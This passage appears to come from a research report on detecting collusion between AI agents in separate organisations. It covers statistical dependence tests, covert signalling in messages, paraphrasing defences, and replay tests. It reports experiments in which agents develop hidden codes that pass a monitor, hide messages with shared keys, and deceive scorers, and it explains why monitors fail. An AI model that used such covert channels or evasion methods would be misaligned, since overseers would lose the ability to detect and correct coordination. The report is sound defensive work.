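Investigators first put both logs on one clock. If the reacting company's clock is 40 seconds slow, a reaction that took 20 seconds will appear to come before its cause. Investigators can measure the difference with an event that both companies recorded, such as the publication of a market price. They then divide the logs into equal intervals, such as five minutes, and list what each system did in each one and what it could already have observed. If the grid company reduced its reserve at 17:00 but published the change in a bulletin at 17:10, the bulletin cannot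 explain an order that the other company's system placed at 17:05.

Next, investigators state what each system should do given its legitimate inputs. For the trading system, these might be the price, the weather forecast, its contracts and its own earlier orders. Investigators can derive the expected behaviour from the system's instructions or by feeding the same inputs to an unrelated model. Fitting a statistical model to past records is easier, but those records may already contain coordination.

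The inputs should include only what a system could observe before it acted. Suppose the price rises whenever the trading system buys or the grid company cuts its reserve, and only then. On evenings when the price rose but the trading system did not buy, the grid company must have cut its reserve. If investigators look only at evenings when the price rose, the two systems will therefore appear dependent even if they ignore each other.

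The last step is to test whether knowing one system's actions still helps to predict the other's. Call the two systems' actions *X* and *Y*, and their legitimate inputs *Z*. The actions are conditionally independent if

P(*X*, *Y* | *Z*) = P(*X* | *Z*) × P(*Y* | *Z*),

which means that anyone who already knows the inputs learns nothing about one system from watching the other. Mutual information measures how much two actions reveal about each other, in bits:

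I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) log₂ [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions. It is zero if the actions are independent, and one bit if two systems always make the same choice between two equally likely options. Averaging it over the possible inputs gives the conditional mutual information, which is zero only if the actions are conditionally independent.

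### Accounting for the weather

Suppose 20% of days are hot. Each of two systems acts with probability 0.5 on a hot day and 0.1 on any other day. Neither system responds to the other.

| Days | Number in a year | Each system acts on | Days both would act if independent | Days both act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hot | 73 | 50% | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Other | 292 | 10% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All | 365 | 18% | 11.8 | 21.2 |

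Each system acts on 18% of days overall, so if they were independent they would both act on 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.2% of days. They actually both act on 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 5.8% of days. With a year of logs, an ordinary test of independence would typically give a p-value of about 0.001. But heat caused all of the excess, so it disappears when hot days and other days are analyzed separately. The mutual information between the systems' actions is about 0.019 bits a day, and the conditional mutual information given heat is zero.

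Investigators have to choose the inputs that matter or use a model that combines them, because grouping days by every input they can think of would leave too few days in most groups to compare. Ten yes-or-no inputs, for example, would divide a year into 1,024 possible groups, most containing one day or none.

### Permutation and timing tests

A permutation test shows how often chance would produce the observed dependence. For the weather example, it works like this:

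1. Sort the days into hot days and other days.
2. Count the days on which both systems acted.
3. Shuffle the trading system's record among the hot days, and separately among the other days, while leaving the grid system's record alone. Each system still acts equally often in each kind of weather, but the shuffle breaks any link between their choices on a particular day.
4. Count the joint days again, and repeat the shuffle 9,999 times.
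5. Add one to the number of shuffles with at least as many joint days as the real record, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much dependence if the null hypothesis is true.

The shuffled records in this example would have about 21 joint days on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. If the real record had 30, roughly one shuffle in 1,000 would have at least as many. A test at α = 0.01% needs at least 9,999 shuffles, because the smallest p-value that 9,999 shuffles can give is 1 in 10,000. Neighbouring days tend to resemble each other, so high counts arise by chance more often than a day-by-day shuffle suggests. Investigators can allow for this by shuffling whole weeks.

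Ghanem proposes a permutation test that shuffles the agents' identities instead of the days. This suits a procurement market, where innocent suppliers should be interchangeable, but a trading system and a grid system do different jobs, so they are not interchangeable.

A timing test checks whether one system tends to act soon after the other. Suppose the trading system places 100 unusual orders, and the grid system reduces its reserve within ten minutes after 24 of them. Investigators move each order's timestamp to the same time on another day with similar weather and prices, count again, and repeat this many times. If these counts average 12 with a standard deviation of about 3, chance is an unlikely explanation for the original 24.

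Investigators rarely know the delay beforehand, and if they try 50 delays, one of them will probably look suspicious by chance. They should compare the largest excess across all 50 delays in the real data with the largest in each shuffled version. They should also test delays in both directions, since in the opening example the trading system bought before the grid system reduced its reserve.

Ghanem combines these tests with measures of unusual wording and tool use, and estimates mutual information with a neural network because real actions have far more than two values. Such estimates tend to be wrong in small samples, so the design compares them with estimates from runs known to be innocent. Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works, and the paper's result tables contain placeholders.

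### Testing 600 pairs every day

Forty systems split equally among four sectors form 600 cross-sector pairs, because there are six pairs of sectors and each gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of systems. Suppose exactly one pair of systems is coordinating, and a regulator tests all 600 pairs daily.

| Pairs tested | α | Power | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
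| 600 | 1% | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 600 | 0.01% | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 87% |
| 60 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 58% |

At α = 1%, the regulator would have about six innocent pairs to investigate every day and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. The stricter threshold halves the power but cuts false alarms 100-fold, to about one every 17 days. The loss of power matters less for a pair that coordinates every day, because the regulator has many chances to catch it. If the results on different days are independent, the stricter test misses such a pair for a whole week about 3% of the time (0.6⁷).

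The 87% figure assumes that every network contains a coordinating pair. If only one network in ten does, the share of alarms that are real falls to about 40%. If none does, which may well be the case today, every alarm is false.

The map of links and a check of who gains from the same price movement might reduce 600 pairs to 60. As the last row of the table shows, even the looser test is then useful, provided that the coordinating pair is among the 60. Systems that control something scarce deserve priority. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that colluding groups in simulated hospitals achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that distributed shared supplies.

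### Accumulating evidence over time

Testing the same pair every day also raises the chance of a false alarm. A pair that is not coordinating, tested daily at α = 1% for a year, has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm if the daily results are independent. Testing only once, at the end of the year, would avoid this but could let coordination continue undetected for months.

Sequential testing lets investigators check as often as they like. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the new records are with and without coordination. The evidence score starts at 1, and investigators multiply it by each new ratio.

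Suppose coordination would make the two systems in the weather example both act on 35% of hot days instead of 25%, without changing how often each one acts. They would then both act or both do nothing on 70% of hot days instead of 50%. Each hot day with matching choices multiplies the evidence for coordination by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and each hot day with different choices multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the systems are not coordinating, both kinds of day are equally common, so the average multiplier is 1.

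The evidence against an innocent pair therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. Ville's inequality limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching £10,000 to 1 in 10,000, however long the game lasts. So an investigator who wants α = 0.01% can raise the alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α = 10,000. Across 600 pairs, the chance of any false alarm is then at most 6%, no matter how long the monitoring continues. Separate daily tests at the same α would produce about 22 false alarms a year.

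If the evidence doubles every week, it passes the threshold in week 14, because 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Weaker coordination takes much longer to detect. In the hot-day example, reaching the threshold would take about 112 hot days on average, spread over about a year and a half.

Investigators who already have a weekly permutation test can convert its p-values into evidence. One of Rose and colleagues' formulas multiplies the evidence by 1 / (2√*p*), so a p-value of 0.0625 doubles it, 0.25 leaves it unchanged and 1 halves it. The guarantee holds only if each week's p-value is valid whatever happened in earlier weeks.

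Sequential testing usually takes longer to confirm coordination than a single test whose length the investigators fixed in advance. It is also slow if coordination begins late, because months of innocent behaviour reduce the accumulated evidence and new signs of coordination must first offset that loss. Change-point tests, which detect when behaviour changed, are better suited to coordination that begins late.

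More seriously, false evidence from a mistake in the list of legitimate inputs also accumulates. An investigator who ignored the weather in the first example would gain about 0.019 bits of evidence a day against two innocent systems. The threshold of 10,000 corresponds to 13.3 bits, so the evidence would cross it in just under two years. Ville's inequality does not protect against this, because it holds only if the investigator has described innocent behaviour correctly.

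### Lessons from bid rigging

Economists have used similar tests to look for secret agreements between companies. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) studied bids for road-maintenance contracts in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota. They predicted each bid from factors that affect costs and competition, such as the firm's distance from the site, how busy it was, its experience in the state and the distance of its nearest rival. They then tested for conditional independence by checking whether two firms' prediction errors were correlated.

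The data covered 138 auctions, and 23 pairs of firms had bid against each other at least four times. Four pairs failed the test at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one failure. Most of the four had met only a handful of times, but one pair had met in 67 auctions, and the correlation between the two firms' errors was −0.52. Chance would produce a correlation that strong about three times in a million. The negative sign fits a scheme in which one firm bids high so that the other can win. Investigators who look only for AI systems that act at the same time would miss systems that coordinate by taking turns.

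A second test, of exchangeability, checks whether a firm responds to its rivals' costs in the same way regardless of who those rivals are. It flagged another pair of firms. Both suspicious pairs included the largest firm in the market, whose owner had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s.

Even so, Bajari and Ye did not conclude that either pair had colluded. They asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were realistic and combined the answers with the bids. Collusion would have implied much higher margins, so competition came out as by far the more probable explanation. The contractors had also corrected an earlier version of the test, which many pairs had failed. They pointed out that knowing a state's regulations affects costs, and most of the failures disappeared once Bajari and Ye included experience in the state. People who run a grid or a trading desk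 may similarly be able to identify a common cause, so investigators should consult them before accusing anyone.

Careful colluders can pass both tests. If every firm works out its competitive bid and adds 10%, the bids stay independent and exchangeable. Schurter (2023), in *Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion*, found that when colluders always bid as if they were competing, such tests flag them no more often than innocent firms. Schurter instead examined how firms respond when something outside their control, such as the entry of a new bidder, increases competition. Colluders tend to respond differently from honest competitors because they were not competing before. Schurter applied this method to timber auctions in British Columbia, flagged four of the most active firms, and estimated the loss at 6.6% of the seller's revenue in a typical auction. Earlier researchers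 had called the evidence from these auctions mixed.

Operators can also test for dependence by introducing random changes themselves. For example, a grid company could toss a coin before each non-urgent reserve reduction and delay the reduction by 20 minutes if the coin lands heads. The weather cannot influence the coin, so it cannot explain a difference in the trading system's orders between delayed and undelayed reductions. If the orders differ before the delay could affect the price or the bulletin, information must be reaching the trading system by another route. This comes closer to the counterfactual test than any analysis of ordinary logs, but it can be used only where a delay is safe.

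A statistical flag is a reason to investigate further. According to *Missing Bids*, a study of Japanese public procurement, such flags help regulators find suspicious firms, but a successful prosecution needs concrete evidence. For AI systems, that evidence might come from a swap test, in which the operator replaces one system's model, or from finding a previously unknown link between the two systems.

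### Detectors built for AI agents

Researchers have begun to build detectors for groups of AI agents. Nakamura and colleagues compare what agents do with what they write. In their simulations, teams of agents share out software tasks, schedule meetings or manage hospital patients, and a formula scores the result. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Nakamura and colleagues define a suspected group's coalition advantage as how much less regret it has than the rest of the team. A large advantage may mean that the group is serving itself at the team's expense.

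Researchers tested 19 models by giving two agents in a team a private channel, without telling them to collude. An AI judge rated their messages 0.51 points more collusive, on a scale from 0 to 5, than messages from teams without the channel. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, but this was not a detectable gain, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. A larger test of one model, GPT-4.1 mini, did find a gain, but the researchers had picked that model because it stood out in the first round.

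Evidence from messages and evidence from actions can therefore conflict, which is a good reason to test both. Some of the suspicious messages may also have been ordinary teamwork, since a private channel gives two agents more opportunity to plan. The method would be hard to apply to a bank and a grid company because they have no joint score to maximise. It also requires investigators to know which agents to suspect. Nakamura and colleagues did not try it across organisations, and most of their teams were copies of a single model.

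*Audit the Whisper*, a 2025 paper by Tailor, combines several black-box tests, including one for mutual information. Ghanem says that the method adapts only to codes from a fixed family and that Tailor tested it on agents without tools. Agents in infrastructure would have tools, which give them more ways to signal. Neither Ghanem nor Rose and colleagues, who also describe the method, mention a trial across organisations.

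*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws a graph of who contacts whom. Each agent or tool is a point, and each message or tool call is a timestamped arrow. A language model checks the points and arrows for violations, and the system compares each chain of arrows with a library of known attack routes. Security experts review and refine the library, because treating every unfamiliar chain as an attack would cause too many false alarms.

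He and colleagues tried this on an email assistant with three agents and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. The method caught emails that tricked the assistant into forwarding a harmful link or revealing the user's calendar, and a text file that led Magentic-One to upload private data. He and colleagues list collusion among the method's targets, but all of these attacks began with text from an outsider, so the tests do not show whether it would catch agents that coordinate on their own initiative. The paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates. The monitor also needs privileged access to all the records of one system, which no company has for its partner's agents.

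The economists Bajari and Ye, by contrast, were able to test bids from separate organisations because all the bids became public after each contract was awarded. A regulator that wanted to test systems in two sectors would first have to obtain comparable records from both.

### Where dependence tests fail

Rare actions leave too little data for these tests to work well. Suppose each of the 40 systems does something unusual on 1% of days, independently of the others. Any given pair will do so on the same day only about once in 27 years, but among 600 pairs the regulator should expect about 22 such coincidences a year. A single coincidence is therefore weak evidence of coordination. If two systems coordinate only once, for example to cause an outage, these tests will almost certainly not reveal it in time.

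An unrecorded common cause makes systems that aren't coordinating look as if they are. Two companies may install the same supplier's update on the same night, buy the same forecast or run agents on similar models. Bajari and Ye found their missing cause because contractors recognised the pattern, but there may be nobody who knows both banking and the power grid well enough to do the same for a bank and a grid company.

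Missing records weaken every test. Ghanem derives an upper limit on the power of any black-box test,

power ≤ α + √(ε/2),

where ε measures how much the records of coordinating systems differ from innocent ones. If ε is 0.005 and α is 1%, no test can catch more than 6% of cases. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and these are independent of each other, the limit falls to 3.5%. The gaps may not be random either, because an agent that can alter its own log can remove the entries that matter.

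Agents can also spread a signal over many sessions so that each one looks harmless. Ghanem suggests giving each agent a permanent identifier, joining its records across sessions and testing them together. Nobody knows how well this would work. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

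Finally, agents may behave differently if they know they are being tested for dependence. They could act together less often, vary their delays or switch to a route that nobody records. Rose and colleagues cite an experiment with a detector that uses models' internal activations rather than activity logs. When colluding agents knew about the monitoring, the detector still mostly ranked them above innocent ones, but the share that scored above a fixed threshold could drop sharply. A threshold that investigators set using agents unaware of the test may therefore be too high for agents that know about it. Operators can keep the details of the test from their agents and vary when they introduce any deliberate delays. But they cannot keep the existence of such tests secret, because future models will probably learn about the published methods from their training data.

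## Looking for hidden signals in messages

If two systems exchange messages, investigators can search the messages for hidden signals and also test the systems' actions for dependence. In 1984, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated the problem with two prisoners who want to plan an escape. A warden reads all their letters and will stop the exchange if one looks suspicious, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. With AI agents, a monitor has the warden's role.

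### How much a monitor can learn from messages alone

Another cryptographer, Christian Cachin, later proposed a measure of how much a hidden signal changes what the warden sees, and Ghanem applies it to AI agents. Let P₀(*m*) be the probability that an innocent sender writes message *m* in a given situation, and P₁(*m*) the probability that a sender with a hidden signal writes it. The relative entropy between ordinary messages and messages with a signal is

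ε = Σ P₀(*m*) ln [P₀(*m*) / P₁(*m*)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages. It is zero if the signal leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose an innocent sender uses two equally good phrases half the time each, while a sender with a signal uses the first one 51% of the time. Then ε = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.51) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.49), or about 0.0002.

This is the ε in the limit on black-box tests of activity logs, and the same limit applies to a monitor that reads messages. A monitor in effect divides all possible messages into those it flags and those it lets through. The difference between its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate, α, cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between P₁ and P₀ for any set of messages. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(ε/2), so

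true-positive rate ≤ α + √(ε/2).

For ε = 0.0002, the second term is √0.0001 = 0.01, so the detection rate of a monitor that reads one message can exceed its false-positive rate by at most one percentage point. If messages are independent, their relative entropies add up, so 1,000 messages have a total ε of 0.2, and the limit rises to √0.1, or about 32 percentage points. The table uses α = 1% and compares this limit with the best possible test in the example, which counts how often the first phrase appears.

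| Messages the monitor reads | Total ε | Ceiling on the true-positive rate | Best possible test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 2% | 1% |
| 250 | 0.05 | 17% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 33% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 100% | 37% |

The ceiling is much higher than the detection rate a monitor would achieve, even one counting exactly the right phrase. By the formula, no monitor could catch 80% of cases with fewer than about 6,200 messages, which would take three weeks to collect on a link that carries one message every five minutes. The best test would need about 25,000 messages, or three months. As with activity logs, missing records lower the ceiling. If the monitor receives only 250 of the 1,000 messages, the ceiling's margin over the false-positive rate halves, from 32 points to 16.

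The formula holds for any monitor that only reads, as long as ε covers everything the monitor sees, including any timing or tool calls it records, which may make ε larger. Adding up ε over many messages requires them to be independent. When messages are positively correlated, the sum can be too low, though Ghanem treats it as a safe overestimate. Two messages can each look ordinary and still form an unusual combination, so a monitor that reads whole conversations can sometimes do better than the table suggests.

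In the worst case for the monitor, ε is zero. Language models can hide messages without changing any of the probabilities if the sender and receiver share a secret key. Denamganaï shows that a monitor that only reads messages then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Nobody can calculate ε for real AI agents, because that requires a large collection of innocent messages for comparison. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement circular for models' written reasoning, since anyone who could assemble such a collection would already know how to recognise a hidden signal. The formula is still useful for planning, because it gives the minimum number of messages a monitor would need to detect a signal of a given strength.

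### How well models hide signals on request

Models can hide short messages when instructed to. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025) reports accuracies of up to 65% for commercial models hiding 24-bit messages, most of which went undetected. Half that length, 12 bits, is enough to specify a five-minute slot in a day and one of eight actions.

Hiding a longer message or reasoning in secret is harder. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) asked 28 models to answer an everyday question while hiding a sequence of digits in the answer. With four-digit sequences, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 92% of the digits and 54% of whole sequences right. With 16-digit sequences, it got only 29% of the digits right. In 83 further trials, no model managed to hide the working of a maths problem in its answer. A later version of *NEST*, with 34 models, found that they solved such problems better after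 writing meaningless filler than by reasoning in hidden form. The models of late 2026 would probably do better on these tests, since average accuracy at hiding digits rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, and much stronger models have appeared since.

*StegoBench* (2026) tests 18 published methods for hiding information to see which ones models can learn from examples. Models learned methods that depend on small, local choices and got as few as 0.2% of the hidden bits wrong, but they were far less reliable with methods that require control over a whole text. Small and medium-sized models often did as well as large ones, so small models deserve suspicion too.

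Most evaluations count a signal only if the receiving model recovers it, which can make models look less capable than they are. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) used ordinary software to check 7,200 responses from three models for the messages they were supposed to hide. In 168 responses, the message was there but the receiving model had missed it. In 706, the message followed patterns that the instructions had not specified. When the researchers extended the software to recognise these patterns, Gemini 3.5 Flash moved from last to first of the three models at hiding messages. A monitor that searches for a fixed list of patterns could also miss such messages.

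How well a monitor detects hidden messages also depends on which model it uses. When Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts and the same rules for reading them, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. In another test, Claude's score rose from 5 to 57 out of 72 after it was told what to look for. An operator should therefore test a monitor on staged signals from the models it will watch, and update its instructions whenever someone discovers a new pattern.

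Ghanem expects tools to extend agents' ability to signal, because they give agents more kinds of output that could carry information.

### Signals that agents develop by themselves

In those evaluations, researchers supplied the hiding method, but agents can also develop one together. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated two organisations responding to a cyberattack. A security provider's agent knew which of four network connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this confidential. It summarised a public report unrelated to the answer. A monitor checked each summary before it reached a customer's agent, which then chose a connection to block. After every round, both agents learned whether the choice was right, and they shared a reward if it was.

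With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the customer's agent chose correctly 98.8% of the time after 60 rounds, compared with 25% for guessing. The monitor approved all the final summaries. Without its memory of earlier rounds, the customer's agent chose correctly only 26% of the time from the same summaries, so it must have learned to read the other agent's wording from experience. When the researchers substituted a summary written for a different connection, the customer's agent blocked that other connection in all 160 tests.

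Other models were less successful as senders. GPT-5.6 Terra did almost as well as Sol, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three of ten games, but the receiver performed near chance with GPT-5.6 Luna's messages. The monitor had some value, since it rejected 90% of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages. But it saw only the public report and one summary at a time, so it could not learn from earlier rounds as the receiver did. Operators should give a monitor the full exchange and its outcomes, although Dineen and colleagues did not test whether this would help.

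The experiment resembles infrastructure more closely than most do, because the two agents worked for different organisations and nobody gave them a code. However, they had an unusually strong reason to develop one, whereas a bank's agent and a grid company's agent would rarely share a reward or learn right away whether a signal had worked. If both gained from the same price movement, they could still get similar feedback from their profits, but it would be slower and noisier.

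Training can produce hidden signals too. Ghanem cites experiments by Yohan Mathew and colleagues in which collusion through hidden messages emerged from badly designed rewards. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from its own summary. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, but the model lost reward if a summary mentioned nationality. The model learned to convey the decision anyway. The original model, without this training, could predict the decision from the summaries equally well, with 88% accuracy, so the signal was not yet secret. In an earlier experiment with the same design, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found that much longer training turned such an open signal into a private one. Developers may therefore be able to notice a signal while other models can still read it.

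### Rewriting messages before delivery

A common defence is to have another model paraphrase each message before it reaches the receiver. A company can do this alone by paraphrasing the messages sent to its own agent. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt in which paraphrasing limited the methods they tested to about three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, sending the 12 bits for a time and an action would take about 4,000 characters, or around 650 words.

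Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of paraphrasing on six kinds of signal, again using loan summaries. They trained a model to hide an applicant's nationality in a summary and to approve or reject the loan based on that summary. The model was right every time with the signal, while the financial details alone would have allowed about 70% accuracy. They then tried a mild paraphraser and an aggressive one told to disrupt every possible signal.

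| Where the signal was | No rewriting | Mild rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Formatting (two signals) | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording (two signals) | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning (two signals) | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Mild rewriting removed only one of the six signals. Aggressive rewriting disrupted the four that were hidden in formatting and wording, but an AI judge found that it also damaged the content of 16% of summaries, compared with about 3% for mild rewriting. In one case it changed annual expenses to monthly expenses but kept the same number, a twelvefold error. A similar error in a grid company's reserve figures could cause more harm than the signal the paraphraser was supposed to remove. Operators should keep figures in fixed fields and rewrite only the free text around them.

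Neither paraphraser had much effect on signals carried by a message's meaning. If a sender signals through its choice of which true facts to mention, a paraphraser that preserves the meaning also preserves the signal. Better paraphrasing cannot solve this, because removing the signal requires changing the information the receiver gets.

Agents may also adapt to paraphrasing. When Dineen and colleagues rewrote only the final messages, the signal the agents had developed stopped working reliably. But when they rewrote every message from the first round, all three pairs of agents they tested still learned to communicate, presumably through differences that survived the rewriting. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but agents may learn which signals survive permanent paraphrasing. Rewriting can also make a hidden message harder to read without removing it, as Tailor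 and colleagues point out, so a failed transmission does not prove that a message is clean.

### Comparing an informed receiver with an outsider

A hidden signal is useful only if it helps the receiver do something, and investigators can measure that help without decoding the signal or knowing what ordinary messages look like. Anwar and colleagues compare the suspected receiver with an uninformed observer of similar ability. Both perform the same task with and without the message. The improvement that the message brings is its usable information, and the steganographic gap is

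gap = (receiver's score with the message − without it) − (observer's score with the message − without it).

Suppose an investigator asks the trading agent from the opening example to predict whether the grid agent will cut its reserve in the next hour. With made-up numbers, the trading agent is right 60% of the time from prices and weather alone and 90% of the time if it also reads the grid company's bulletin. An uninvolved agent improves only from 60% to 66% with the same bulletin. The trading agent gains 30 percentage points and the outsider gains 6, so the gap is 24 points, or 80% of the trading agent's gain.

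In a simple coin-tracking task, the measure changed with what the observer knew. Messages from a model trained to write in code raised that model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points and that of an observer that knew half of the code words by 37, a gap of 15 points. The messages were almost useless to an observer that knew none of the code words. In the loan experiment, the gap was between 27 and 52 points for all six signals, including the two, carried in the meaning, that paraphrasing had failed to remove. The measure can work even when ε is zero, because it depends on what the receiver does with a message and not on how unusual the message looks.

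The test requires the investigator to choose the right thing to predict. A hidden message about next week's maintenance would not improve predictions of this evening's reserve. The investigator must also be able to replay the message safely, and the signal must take effect during the test. An agent that stores the information and acts on it months later would show no gap.

A gap may also arise because the observer is less capable or is unfamiliar with the messages' style. In the loan experiment, one observer was right only 48% of the time until Anwar and colleagues had it rewrite each summary in its own style, which raised its accuracy to 65%. They recommend comparing several observers. A suspected agent could also hide its advantage by deliberately doing badly, but to match the observer's performance it would have to guess how well the observer would do.

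### Rewording a message and watching the reaction

The steganographic gap shows that an agent can extract hidden information, but not that it uses the information in its work. Denamganaï tests this more directly by comparing how the suspected partner and an uninvolved copy of it react when a message is reworded. The copy runs on the same model and sees the same public history, but it lacks the partner's private instructions, memory and notes. The test works from logs:

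1. Find a past decision that the partner made after receiving a message from the suspected sender.
2. Have a paraphraser reword the message, and check that the meaning is the same.
3. Give the partner's recorded input to a fresh instance of its model several times, first with the original message and then with the reworded one.
4. Repeat this with the uninvolved copy.
5. For each of them, measure how much the rewording changed its actions, and subtract the copy's change from the partner's.

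Suppose the partner keeps its price in all five replies to the original message but lowers it in four of five replies to the reworded one. The total variation distance between the two sets of actions is 0.8. Models answer somewhat randomly, so the test also compares two batches of replies to the original message. If those differ by 0.2, subtracting that from 0.8 gives the partner a net reaction of 0.6. If the copy's net reaction is zero, the gap between the partner and the copy is 0.6.

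Denamganaï tried this in the 50 simulated markets mentioned earlier, ten for each of five conditions. Each market had three sellers and three buyers and lasted ten simulated hours. The table splits the last condition into hours when the sender's plain words agreed with its hidden code and hours when they contradicted it. It also shows how many markets the two message monitors flagged in each condition.

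| Condition | Gap (95% interval) | Monitor of one seller | Monitor of all sellers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus and hidden code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
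| Code and plain words that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and plain words that disagree | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The gap was large whenever the sellers had a code and close to zero whenever they did not. It arose because rewording the messages changed the partner's behaviour but hardly affected the copy's. When the sender stated its intention openly, the copy responded to the meaning, but the gap stayed near zero because rewording leaves the meaning intact. The test can therefore distinguish a private code from open communication, though it misses collusion through a joint bonus alone.

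Both monitors failed, as described earlier. The one that read everybody's messages flagged more markets without collusion than markets with only a hidden code, and it never named the right pair of sellers. Some of its false alarms are understandable, because sellers in the markets without collusion talked openly about price floors, which would interest a real competition authority. But even if those alarms were justified, the monitor did not help an investigator find the code.

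The replays seem reliable. The partner's most common reply matched its recorded action for 84% of messages in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. A model judged that at least 94% of the rewordings kept the original meaning, though the same model had written them.

The main weakness is that the case was easy. Denamganaï chose a code that rewording would destroy, wrote the sender's messages and told the partner the code. The agents did not know about the test, and all ran on the same model. A signal carried by a message's meaning would produce no gap, because rewording would preserve it.

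A habit that comes from the shared model could also escape detection, since the partner and its copy would both react to it. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider that runs on another provider's model. The experiment by Dineen and colleagues raises a similar problem, because the agents' code existed only in the receiver's memory of earlier rounds. A copy with the same memory would probably react just as the receiver did, so investigators should test one copy with that memory and one without it.

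A positive gap does not prove wrongdoing either, because agents that have worked together for months may develop a harmless shorthand that rewording would also disrupt. The investigator still has to find out what purpose the private understanding serves, for example by checking whether it leads the trading agent to buy just before the grid company reduces its reserve.

### Running the test across two companies

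The test does not require access to a model's internals, unlike probes that read its activations. But the tester needs the partner's complete recorded inputs, including its private instructions and any notes it kept, and the same version of the model with the same settings. The replays must run in a simulated environment so that they do not place real orders. To build the uninvolved copy, the tester must also separate public from private information in each input, which will be difficult if the operator's logs mix the two.

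The receiving company already has most of the inputs for this test, and its own logs contain the sender's messages. The trading company could test its agent's reactions to the grid company's bulletin without asking the grid company for anything. If the trading company is unwilling, a regulator could require the test, or ask for the inputs and run the test itself, but those inputs may reveal the company's trading strategy. If the messages go both ways, each company has to test its own agent.

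The test is manageable for a few suspicious pairs. Denamganaï used 46 replies for each message, or 1,840 for a sample of 40 messages. Testing all 600 cross-sector pairs from the earlier example in both directions would take 1,200 tests and about 2.2 million replies. With 95% intervals, about 2.5% of tests on innocent pairs would show a gap above zero by chance, or around 30 false alarms. The test is better suited to pairs already flagged by a dependence test on their activity logs, with a stricter threshold than in the experiment.

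The model version needed for a replay may no longer be available by the time anyone becomes suspicious. An operator that runs downloaded weights can keep a copy, but one that uses a hosted model depends on the developer, so its contract should require the developer to keep each version available for as long as the operator keeps its logs.

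## Reading agents' written reasoning and internal activations

A replay can show that an agent reacted to a hidden signal, but not what the agent was trying to do. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often describes their plans. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, can contain further evidence. People can read the reasoning directly, but they need a probe to interpret activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns from examples which activation patterns go with a property such as deception.

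### What agents write before they act

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote openly about what they were doing, in plain language that a monitor could have understood. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent reasoned, "We've found other agents!" when it came across the message board. An agent that organised much of the work wrote about how to delegate tasks and avoid duplicated effort. OpenAI adds that its models reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the automatic scorer.

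OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of agents in training, in tests of its most capable models and in its staff's coding work. The monitors look for behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Before the incident, this monitoring focused on coding agents rather than research runs.

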